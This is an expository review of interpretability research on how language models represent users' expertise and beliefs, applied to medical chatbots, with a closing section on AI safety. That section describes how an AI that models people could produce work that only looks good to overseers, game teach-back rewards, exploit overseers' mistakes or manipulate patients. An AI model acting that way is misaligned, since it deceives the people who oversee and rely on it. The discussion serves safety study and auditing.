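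For each pair, the researchers subtracted the neutral activations from the cued ones and measured the size of the difference. They compared this with the shift in recommendations, measured by the films' plot summaries or by how many of the films GPT-4o associated with the group. The correlation between the two was highest, at 0.87, for Llama-3-8B with cues to an Asian user. It was much weaker for cues to a white user, which did not significantly change any model's recommendations.

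Some correlation is expected, because the model computes its recommendations from its activations, and the researchers measured the layers that affected the output most. As a stronger test, they averaged the differences for each kind of cue to get a direction, then removed that direction from the activations while the model answered. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction in conversations with cues to race and age lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In some other settings, removal did little or also suppressed the effect of the second cue.

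The 13-point drop came from a strength of 5, the highest tested. A strength of 1 removes the signal exactly, while a strength of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. The result shows that the direction can influence the recommendations, but the drop overstates the effect of removing the signal.

Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer who the user is. A model that has just read about Kwanzaa may simply be following the cue, recommending films with Black characters because they continue the subject. Another result also suggests this. They tried to reconstruct the internal effect of two cues together from the effects of each cue alone. When they used effects from the same scenario, the fit averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect. When they used effects from a different scenario with cues to the same groups, it fell to about 0.10. Most of the signal was therefore specific to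 the conversation, and only a small part was common to users with the same apparent identity.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* also found that topic mattered more than identity. The researchers placed the same questions after thousands of real conversations. Models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor about the same symptoms if the earlier conversation had been about pets. Answers differed between groups by at most two questions in 50, and education was among the traits that made the least difference. That is a much smaller effect than *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* reported when models were told how educated the user was.

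A similar removal experiment could test for a reader profile in medical conversations. Researchers could find a direction using only spelling mistakes, then remove it while the model answers a patient who spells perfectly but mentions leaving school at 14. If the explanation became less simple, both cues would have to act through a shared estimate of the reader. If nothing changed, each cue might have a separate effect.

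### Readable, steerable and used

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) looked in models' activations for the kind of thinking a question demands. It points out that a model can organize information in its activations without using it. The study also compared its probes with classifiers given only the text, a control that would be useful for probes of a reader profile too. If word counts predict a reader's education as well as the activations do, the probe may have detected only the wording.

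A probe that reads a trait well may also be poor at changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference between the two groups' averages than the direction that read best. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference in averages did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. But for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in averages.

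A simplified case shows how a probe can detect expertise well but be a poor direction for steering. Suppose one activation rises with both the user's expertise and the length of the message, and a second rises only with length. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, because that cancels out length. But steering along the probe's weights would also lower the second activation, as if the message had become shorter. Steering along the difference between the average activations for experts and novices would leave the second activation unchanged, provided both groups write messages of similar length.

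The expertise score may have the reverse problem. Fuentes and Mueller built their direction from a difference in averages, which is a sensible choice for steering. But in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, such directions were much worse than the best probes at telling two classes apart. Those tests did not cover traits of users, so the result may not apply to expertise. Still, small differences in the score between groups of users could come from something other than perceived expertise.

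Steering can also change a model's guesses about several traits at once. Holmov and colleagues compressed each model's guesses about a user into a short list of numbers and used that list to steer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the targeted guess 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering, but it also changed 37 percent of the guesses about other traits. A chatbot steered towards "less educated" might therefore write more simply because it treats the user as younger.

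Even when steering along a direction changes a model's output, the model may not normally rely on that direction. Fuentes and Mueller also had the models decide whether to hire applicants for an IT job. When they steered Llama-3-8B strongly away from expertise, the share of applicants it hired fell from 95 to 41 percent. Without steering, though, the applicants it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so differences in expertise apparently didn't determine its decisions.

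### What a profile leaves out

A reader profile would explain much of how models adjust the difficulty of an explanation. The expertise direction is reasonable evidence that some small models have at least a rough profile of this kind. The studies of unstated cues are less convincing, because the topic of a conversation could account for much of what they found.

But an expertise score is a single number, so it can't record a particular false belief. The man who uses his steroid inhaler for breathlessness and the factory worker who thinks it closes the lungs could have identical scores, though they need different corrections. Separate scores for subjects such as asthma and blood pressure would be more specific, but they still wouldn't record what the patient has got wrong. At best, a model could use such a score, like a health literacy level, to estimate how likely someone is to know a fact.

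Steering could show whether a model uses anything more specific than a general profile of the user. The retired nurse, for example, writes that she takes her blood pressure tablet when she has a headache. Researchers could steer the model towards "novice" and then towards "expert", each time asking it to explain the treatment and to predict what she will do tomorrow if she feels well. If the profile controls the difficulty of the explanation, the explanation should change. If steering towards "expert" also made the model predict that she will take the tablet, despite what she wrote, its prediction would depend on the kind of person she seems to be. If it still predicted that she will skip the tablet, the prediction would have to come from either the words of her message or a representation of what she believes about this treatment.

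## How models represent what a particular person believes

To track a patient's misconception, a model must represent that patient's belief separately from the truth. Researchers have looked for such representations in models reading short stories about people who miss something. They have found good evidence of these representations, at least when the model is asked what someone believes.

### Decoding and steering a character's belief

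Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories about what a character believes. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", ran the text through Mistral-7B-Instruct, and trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether the sentence was true and whether Noor would believe it.

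The activations came from attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the sentence was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate. A probe couldn't have achieved this just by detecting the words "does not see", because half the added sentences match Noor's belief in either version, so the activations must have combined what happened with what she saw.

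The researchers also steered Mistral. Without steering, it correctly answered only 33 percent of questions about false beliefs, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two options. Steering it along the direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false" raised its accuracy to 66 percent, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95 to 85 percent. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

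Steering made Mistral better at telling the two versions of a story apart. It got both right 58 percent of the time, up from 31, so the result isn't just a preference for the pitcher's old contents. The results for DeepSeek-7B are less convincing. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 percent, but it got both versions right only 38 percent of the time, compared with 37 before. Steering also helped Mistral less with predicting what the character would do, which is the kind of prediction a clinician needs to make. Its accuracy on false beliefs in those questions rose from 30 to 41 percent.

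### Looking back at what a character saw

Probes can show that a model contains information about a belief, but not how the model worked it out. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B work out beliefs. In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee.

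The model processes the story before the question appears, and its activations at the word "beer" encode that this drink goes with the first character and the first container. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model forms a matching label for the second character and the second container. It uses this label to find the position of the right drink, then retrieves the word "coffee" from that position. Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback.

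Their best evidence comes from copying activations between stories. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea, then copied the activations at its last token into the original story. Copying from the later layers of Llama-3-70B changed the answer from coffee to tea, as expected if those layers already held the answer. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to beer, which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations must have encoded something like "the drink mentioned first", which was tea in the second story but beer in the original.

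If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses another lookback to retrieve information about her when it reaches the question. Otherwise, the correct answer to what Bob believes about Carla's container is "unknown". Copying the activations for the visibility sentence from a story where Bob could see Carla changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink in her container. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves.

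These experiments used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so they show how the model succeeds but not how often. Bob also doesn't know what Carla poured, which is different from having a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalizes to the collection that Noor's story comes from, where characters do hold false beliefs.

### A slot and a selector

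In July 2026, Steele and colleagues studied where a model separates a false belief from the truth. Suppose a text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues found that the model uses one kind of slot for both beliefs and facts, rather than a separate store for each. A separate selector, which they call a router, determines whether the question gets the belief or the fact.

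They found the slot with a swap experiment. In one text Anna believes the cup is blue, and in another she believes it is red. A search method looks for a small part of the model's activations that changes the answer when researchers copy it from one text to the other. When they copy only this part from the red text into the blue one, the model answers that Anna thinks the cup is red.

A slice that the researchers found using one kind of question, about beliefs or about reality, shifted answers to the other kind 87 to 95 percent as much as it shifted answers to the same kind. If the slice belonged to a store for beliefs, it should have had little effect on questions about reality. The slot therefore holds "blue" or "red" in the same format, whether the color is a belief or a fact.

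To find the selector, the researchers looked at the end of the question. For example, they would take a slice of the activations from the end of a separate text saying that Ben believes a hat is green, and insert it at the end of the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the model normally completes with the true color, red. If the slice carried a color, the answer should become green. If it carried only an instruction to use the belief, the answer should become blue, the color Anna believes the cup is.

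In these tests, the answer always changed to the believed color and never to the color from the other text. A slice from a text about reality changed answers about belief to the true color. The two selectors were largely separate, since using the wrong one had at most 28 percent of the effect of the right one. These results held in versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

Removing a selector also disrupted the model's ordinary answers. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief selector lowered accuracy on belief questions from 95.6 percent to zero, and removing the reality selector lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2.2 percent. Removing a random slice of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on the selectors when it answers normally, which copying alone could not establish.

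### Beliefs that the text states or implies

Steele and colleagues call a belief asserted when the text states it directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue." When the text says only what someone saw, the model has to infer the belief. In one story, Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, so the model has to infer that Carol still believes it is blue. In a clinic, the man with the inhalers could say outright that the steroid opens his lungs, but a chatbot has to infer that a patient still believes her old dose is current if she hasn't opened the message about the new one.

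Asserted and derived beliefs seem to use the same slot. In the models without instruction training, a slice that the researchers found using one kind of belief controlled the other kind 74 to 97 percent as well as it controlled the first. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, the slice for asserted beliefs controlled derived beliefs only 47 percent as well as asserted ones, perhaps because training added something specific to the derivation.

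Only derived beliefs depended on what the person saw. When the researchers changed the story so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B switched its answer to Ben's color in 99 percent of cases. Adding a sentence about what someone saw almost never changed an asserted belief. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model writes asserted beliefs directly into the slot, but fills the slot for derived beliefs through the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. They have not located the circuit that derives these beliefs.

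A patient can also state a belief and later see something that should change it. GPT-4o-mini tracked this kind of change fairly well in 80 stories in which a character held a belief about the color of a cup. If the character saw someone paint the cup a different color, the model updated the character's belief to the new color 91 percent of the time. If the character didn't see the cup being painted, the model kept the character's original belief 84 percent of the time.

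### What the controls rule out

Steele and colleagues designed their stories to rule out recency and copying. The slot worked for materials as well as colors. The belief selector also worked when the text used "reckons" or "is convinced" instead of "believes", though the researchers tested this in only one model.

Models seem to gain this ability between 3 and 7 billion parameters, where they start to answer the Carol question correctly whatever the order of events. Some of this jump comes from the prompt, because Qwen2.5-3B also got 87 percent right without depending on the order when it was given four worked examples. Size mattered more when a text gave both a belief and a conflicting fact. On those texts, worked examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 95 percent, but the smaller model only learned to rely on the order of the sentences.

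The slot doesn't mark beliefs as beliefs in the part of the activations that controls the answer, but that information is present elsewhere in the activations. A linear probe at the color word could perfectly distinguish colors that came from a sentence about belief from those that came from a sentence about reality. A probe study of the same model could easily have concluded that the model separates beliefs from facts at the color word.

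The controls also leave open whether any of this is specific to minds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that the same slot and a similar selector handle paintings, memories and hypotheticals, such as a flower that is red in reality and purple in a portrait. A model could therefore keep "blue according to Anna" separate from "red in fact" without representing that Anna's belief guides what she does. Unlike the content of a painting, a patient's false belief about her dose affects her actions, leading her to take the wrong number of tablets.

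### The Mechanist study

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system, running on Claude Opus 4.7 in this case, that proposes and tests hypotheses about how models work. In a project on belief, the system reports separate attention heads for "personal belief" and "attributed belief". The "personal belief" questions mention someone's conflicting belief and then ask for a fact, so despite their names, the two categories don't separate what a speaker believes from what the speaker says someone else believes.

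For example, a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asks where it actually is. The right answer is New Jersey. The attributed-belief question opens the same way but asks where James thinks the final is. A third type asks where the final is without mentioning anyone's belief.

In Pythia-1B, disabling one attention head lowered accuracy on attributed beliefs from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the facts in the James prompts stayed at 71 percent. Disabling three other heads lowered accuracy on those facts from 78 to 21 percent but raised accuracy on attributed beliefs to 100 percent. Disabling random heads made little difference, so these particular heads matter for the task.

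These heads may not represent beliefs, though. Los Angeles is the only answer that appears in the prompt, so a model could get the attributed-belief question right by copying it. Suppose one head copies the city and the other three help the model recall the fact instead. Disabling those three would leave the model copying every time, which would produce this pattern. Adding a second person who believes the final is in Dallas would help separate the two explanations, because the model would have to match each city to the right person.

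The division into a few specialized heads is also less clear in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, the "personal belief" group contains 25 heads. Amplifying the relevant heads, based on the study's findings, improved accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. The largest gain was in a model where the search had not clearly located the heads, so the gains only weakly support the underlying theory.

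The study tested closed models only through their answers. GPT-5.4 reported the attributed belief correctly 49 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69 percent, although all three almost always got the facts right. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a far smaller model, scored 99.8 percent on attributed beliefs. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the closed models took multiple-choice stress tests while the small ones completed sentences. As with KaBLE, a model trained as an assistant may also have treated a question about a false belief as a request for the truth.

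The Mechanist study has one advantage over the cup stories for medical purposes. The model has to rely on its training for the truth about the World Cup, just as a chatbot has to rely on its training for the fact that a steroid inhaler works slowly. The study's test set also includes medical errors, such as James's belief that antibiotics treat malaria.

### From story characters to patients

In the cup stories, a narrator tells the model both what is true and what Anna believes, whereas a patient presents only his own version, as true. The model has to keep its medical knowledge separate from what the patient asserts, and it may not fully succeed. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study of conversations between two language models in which one model's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether a statement was true. A probe trained to detect that a patient believes a claim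 could therefore be detecting that the model itself now represents the claim as less likely to be false.

The beliefs in the stories are also much simpler than a patient's. A slot that holds "blue" only has to supply that word. The man's belief about his steroid inhaler affects what he does both on good days and during an attack, and it may be connected to other beliefs about asthma. If a model represented his belief in a useful way, changing that representation should change its predictions for both situations. The cup experiments don't test predictions like these.

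The most important difference may be that a story ends with a question about the character's belief, which prompts the model to look the belief up. Steele and colleagues describe the model as re-reading the belief from the text when asked, and they found that it usually gives the true answer when a question mentions neither belief nor reality. A patient who asks about a flu shot doesn't prompt the chatbot to consider what she believes about her tablets, so it could have everything it needs to work out her mistake and still never do so.

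Retrieval on demand is one possible explanation for the gap between inferring a belief and using it, which SimpleToM tests for. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found a similar gap in older models.

Conversations also have several participants whose beliefs change as they talk. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by two simple automata that responded to each other. The transformers kept an estimate of each automaton's hidden state in a separate part of their activations, and the researchers could change one estimate without changing the other. This suggests that training on interactions can produce a separate record for each participant. But these are estimates of an automaton's state, and the automata have no beliefs.

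No study seems to have probed a model's internal estimate of which facts its user believes, although a short search of recent preprints could easily have missed one. Holmov and colleagues come closest with their work on reading and changing a model's guesses about its user, but those guesses concern the user's attributes rather than beliefs about particular facts. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) has a model write a summary of what a student knows, including any misconceptions, and uses it to predict the student's later answers. A clinic could use something similar, but a model that can write such a summary on request may not keep track of what a patient knows unless asked.

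### An experiment with the user's own beliefs

To fill this gap, researchers could write long conversations between a chatbot and a patient with asthma. The patient is right or wrong about what her steroid inhaler does and, independently, about whether to rinse her mouth after using it. She states her belief about the inhaler in half the conversations and only reveals it in the other half, perhaps by mentioning that she stopped on the stairs, used the steroid and waited for it to work. Her writing is fluent in half of each group and full of errors in the rest. In all 16 versions of each conversation, she also mentions a brother who has asthma and understands his inhalers, and her last message asks about a flu shot.

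Scripts would be better here than simulated patients. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students dropped their assigned misconception at similarly high rates whether they got feedback on that misconception, got feedback on a different one, or were only told that their answer was wrong. A simulated patient who did the same would no longer hold the belief the researchers thought they were probing.

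The researchers would train a probe on the activations at the end of the last message to detect what the patient believes about the steroid. They would train it on conversations where she states the belief and test it on those where she only reveals it, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. They would then look for a slice of activations to swap, copying it from a patient who thinks the steroid relieves breathlessness to one who knows that it prevents attacks. The effects of the swap should depend on what the slice represents:

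| After the swap | Her belief about the steroid | A reader profile | The model's own view of the steroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that she will skip the steroid on a good day | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Predicts that she won't rinse her mouth | No change | More often | No change |
| Says, when asked for the facts, that the steroid relieves breathlessness | No | No | Yes |
| Predicts that her brother will skip his steroid | No change | No change | Perhaps |
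| Explains in simpler language | No change | Yes | No change |

If the slice represents her belief and the chatbot uses it to decide what to explain, the swap should also make its reply about the flu shot more likely to mention what the steroid is for. If the swap changed both her predicted behavior and the model's statement of the facts, the result would be ambiguous, because the slot in the cup stories was used for both belief and reality. The researchers would then also have to look for a selector.

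Researchers could extend the conversations to include teach-back. After the chatbot explains the steroid, one patient correctly describes what she would do in a situation the chatbot hasn't mentioned, while another repeats its sentence word for word. The probe's estimate that the patient understands should rise more for the first patient. Its estimate of her belief about rinsing her mouth should not change, since nobody has discussed rinsing.

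The probe might fail to detect the patient's belief at the end of the flu-shot question, but detect it reliably after the researchers ask what she will do tomorrow. That would suggest the model infers her belief only when a question calls for it. A developer could then try having the chatbot predict what the patient will do before each reply.

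## What these tests can say about a medical model meant to know little about minds

A chatbot that predicts what each patient will do before it replies should teach better. But some AI safety researchers would prefer certain systems to lack this ability, because an AI that understands people well is also better able to mislead them. If a developer tried to build a medical model without this ability, tests of tailoring and teach-back could help check whether the developer had succeeded.

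### The case for AI without models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, call for more research on advanced AI that does not learn what people want, approve of or are likely to do. Their main reason is that such an AI is easier to audit. In their example, an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the design before building it. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, but an AI that also knows what people approve of may produce one that only looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

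The same could happen with teach-back. If developers reward a chatbot when patients restate the plan correctly, a chatbot that can model how patients talk could learn to get correct restatements from patients who don't understand the plan.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. An AI with a good psychological model of its overseers could predict their mistakes, so a fault in its goals would do more damage. Two of their other reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, an AI that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think human modeling adds only a little to this last risk.

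Later work makes similar points about theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict what they will do. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes it as "dual-use" because an AI needs it both to understand people's goals and to manipulate or deceive them. Nguyen's *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) includes invasion of privacy among the risks. In a clinic, a chatbot might work out from a patient's questions that he has stopped taking his tablets and doesn't want his doctor to know.

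In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany proposes a legal ban on training AI on research in behavioral economics and neuroscience, with possible exceptions for medical research and for educational tools isolated from the internet and other AI programs. He concedes that an AI might discover the same human weaknesses from how people communicate.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise several objections to their own proposal to avoid human models. It is hard to tell an AI what to do in a complicated situation if it has no idea what people want, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. Supervising an AI's reasoning, and not just its results, also teaches it about people, so avoiding human models could mean giving up a useful safety check.

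### Why medicine is a hard case

Some medical systems, such as programs that measure tumors on scans or check whether two drugs interact, could probably work without a model of the patient. That is harder for a system that talks with patients. A woman who says she takes no medicines may not count her inhaler as one, so to list her medicines accurately, the system has to consider what she means by the word.

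Medical text also mixes facts about the body with facts about what patients think. A clinic note might read: "Thinks the preventer opens the airways, so only uses it when wheezy. Peak flow 60 percent of expected." The patient's belief helps explain the low peak flow. If a developer removes the whole note, the model loses an example of poorly controlled asthma. If the developer removes only the first sentence, and the record still lists the preventer as a steroid inhaler, the model may learn from the low peak flow that the steroid doesn't work.

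Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. A medical chatbot in between could be worse than either. It might give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated and still fail to notice what any of them has misunderstood. A reader profile might also be enough for crude manipulation, since the chatbot could use it to pick out the patients least likely to question a recommendation. A developer worried about manipulation would therefore have to remove the profile as well as the ability to track beliefs.

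### Grading the evidence in an audit

Aoshima (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, argues that safety evaluations should measure theory of mind. In a series of open-weight models, Aoshima found that reading comprehension had improved without a comparable improvement in theory of mind. An auditor could look for a similar gap in a medical model whose developer claims that it can't track patients' beliefs. Some results would count against that claim much more than others:

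| What the model does | How it could do this without tracking beliefs | Evidence of tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Writes more simply for a patient who misspells words | It has learned that plain answers follow plain questions | Weak |
| Corrects a false statement by the patient | It compares the statement with medical facts | Weak |
| Passes the dose-change test | It has learned what people with unopened messages usually do | Moderate |
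| Predicts an error that the patient hasn't stated | It would need a rule for an unusual combination of clues | Strong, if the error is rare |

The test should use a rare patient error, because a model could predict a common one, such as skipping the steroid, without working out what the patient believes. Suppose a man asks whether his lungs could get stuck open if he loses his red steroid inhaler. He seems to share the factory worker's belief that the steroid closes the lungs after the blue inhaler has opened them. The auditor asks the model what he will do after using the blue inhaler before a football match. A model that has worked out his belief should predict that he will take a puff of the red one soon afterwards, which few other patients would do.

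Some invented numbers show how much the two kinds of evidence differ. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the model tracks beliefs. If 90 percent of models that track beliefs would write more simply for a poor speller, and 80 percent of models that don't would do the same, seeing the simpler writing hardly changes the estimate:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

If 60 percent of models that track beliefs would predict the extra puff, but only 5 percent of the others, a correct prediction raises the estimate a great deal:

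0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.05) = 0.92

A wrong prediction lowers it much less:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.95) = 0.30

The football question is therefore a good way to show that a model tracks beliefs, but a much weaker way to show that it doesn't, as this developer wants to do.

### False alarms and misses

Leaflets are likely to cause false alarms in these tests. Many asthma leaflets warn readers not to rely on a preventer for sudden breathlessness, and a model trained on them might add the warning to every answer about inhalers. It would then appear to have guessed a patient's mistake. The auditor can check for this by including patients who clearly understand their inhalers and asking the model to predict what they will do.

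The wording of a question can also cause false alarms. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed the OLMo 2 and Pythia models through several stages of training and found the same bias towards attributing false beliefs after "thinks" that Trott and colleagues had reported. If every patient in the audit is mistaken, a model with this bias will appear to track patients' beliefs better than it does.

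A model may also fail the audit for reasons unrelated to minds, such as being unable to follow a medical record. One control is to ask about an object as well as a person. Suppose the patient has a medication list on her fridge, printed before her dose changed. A model that can work out which dose is on the list, but not which dose she will take, probably lacks something specific to reasoning about people. Such a model may be difficult to build. Steele, Wen and Han found that the same internal slot handled beliefs, paintings and memories, so a model that can track an outdated list may already have much of what it needs to track an outdated belief.

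An audit can also miss an ability when the prompt doesn't bring it out or when the auditor tests the model too early. Rivière and Jones found that success on false-belief tasks appeared relatively late in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training improved performance most when the character's belief was false and the story left it implicit. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites a study in which models trained to follow instructions outperformed children on a series of such tasks, while base models, which lacked this training, did not. An audit of the base model would therefore reveal little about the finished product.

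How a model talks about minds is also a poor guide to what it knows about them. Developers often train models not to claim consciousness or feelings. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) examines whether this training also weakens theory of mind and, as its title indicates, finds that a model's theory of mind can be separated from its claims about having a mind. A chatbot that never mentions anyone's inner life may still predict well what patients believe.

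To look for a hidden ability, the auditor can fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of patients' mistaken beliefs about asthma, then test it on blood pressure. If the model improves quickly, it either had the ability already or could easily acquire it. The difference hardly matters for a model with public weights, because anyone could fine-tune it the same way, but it matters more for one that patients can reach only through a hospital's website. Probing can also reveal a representation that doesn't show in the model's answers, but studies of filtered training data show that probes can give false positives too.

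### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training text but kept biology, then trained models on the result. A medical developer could use the same methods to remove text about minds and keep the medicine. The researchers compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens damaged its handling of medical text as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 7,000 would. Removing documents did as much damage as a cut by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little or no loss in other subjects.

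However, a linear probe could still tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford suspect the models had learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. The filtered models did worse when the probe had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, a medical model trained without text about beliefs might represent that a sentence concerns a belief, but not which belief. The auditor should therefore test whether the probe can distinguish a patient who thinks the steroid relieves breathlessness from one who thinks it closes the lungs.

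Knowledge left out of a model's training can be hard to restore by further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that might be relevant to weapons and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of that kind of text, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. But the models could use the missing information when a passage in the prompt supplied it. A hospital that put a guide to common inhaler mistakes in its chatbot's prompt might therefore restore much of what the developer had left out.

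*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives less reason for confidence in filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then fine-tuned the resulting models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only around 100,000 tokens, roughly 0.0005 percent of its original training text, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. They then tried suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining by regularly adding a training step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many but still only 0.01 percent of the original training text.

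The two studies may disagree largely because they measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next token of an article. That prediction depends partly on vocabulary and style, and a model could learn the style of medical writing long before it learned many facts.

Belief tracking is probably harder to remove than either. Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, but novels, news reports and emails are full of people acting on false beliefs. Small traces may also be enough for a model to learn it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

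### Training with and without patients' beliefs

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* repeats an earlier suggestion to train some models on text that includes words such as "know" and "believe" and others on text without them, then compare the models' theory of mind. Studies of people give some reason to expect a difference. Trott and colleagues cite evidence linking exposure to language with reasoning about mental states, though not all of it shows cause and effect.

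A medical version would need three models. The first would train on all the text, the second on text with passages about patients' beliefs removed, and the third on text with an equal amount of other medical material removed, to show the effect of having less training text. Researchers would give all three a medical exam, the question about the list on the fridge and the question about the football match. If the second model matched the third on the exam and the list question but did worse on the football question, the filter would have removed roughly what it was supposed to. Researchers could then fine-tune the second model on the missing text and count how many tokens it needed to catch up, as Glarou and Jaggi did.

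Removing words like "know" and "believe" wouldn't be enough. After a story about an unread message, a model could still learn from "She took two tablets, as she had every evening" that people act on what they believe. The models would also have to be large enough. Rivière and Jones found that above-chance performance on false-belief tasks depended on both model size and the amount of training, so three small models might all fail, leaving no difference to compare. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are probably large enough, since Steele and colleagues found the ability in models of about that size. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison with medical models.

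### Leaving teach-back to a clinician

If the filter worked, the model would be a worse teacher. It could still explain in plain words that the man with the headaches should take one tablet a day, but it would be less likely to find out why he doesn't. Nobody knows how much patients would lose, because the clinical studies don't show which part of teach-back helps. A program that reads scans would lose little without a model of the patient, and the filter may be worth using there as a precaution. For a chatbot whose job is to teach patients, the loss seems more likely than the manipulation the filter is meant to prevent.

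Alternatively, the model could prepare the explanation and a clinician could do the teach-back. The model could supply the facts, draft a plain-language version and print questions that clinicians had written in advance, such as what the patient will do with the steroid inhaler tomorrow if she feels fine. A nurse would ask the questions, judge from the answers what the patient understood and decide how to correct any mistakes, so the model would never need to see the answers. This would also provide the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because a nurse would check the patient's understanding instead of the system that wrote the explanation.

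Leaving teach-back to clinicians could mean that nobody does it, because they do it far less often than they think. The model could remind them, which requires no knowledge of the patient's mind.

A hospital could also use a separate, narrow program that compares patients' answers with a short list of known misconceptions about each drug and shows the nurse the closest match. It would hold information about a few beliefs rather than people in general, much like the walled-off educational tools that Skladany might exempt. It would miss the factory worker's belief unless someone had listed it, so the nurse would still have to follow up any answer that didn't match.
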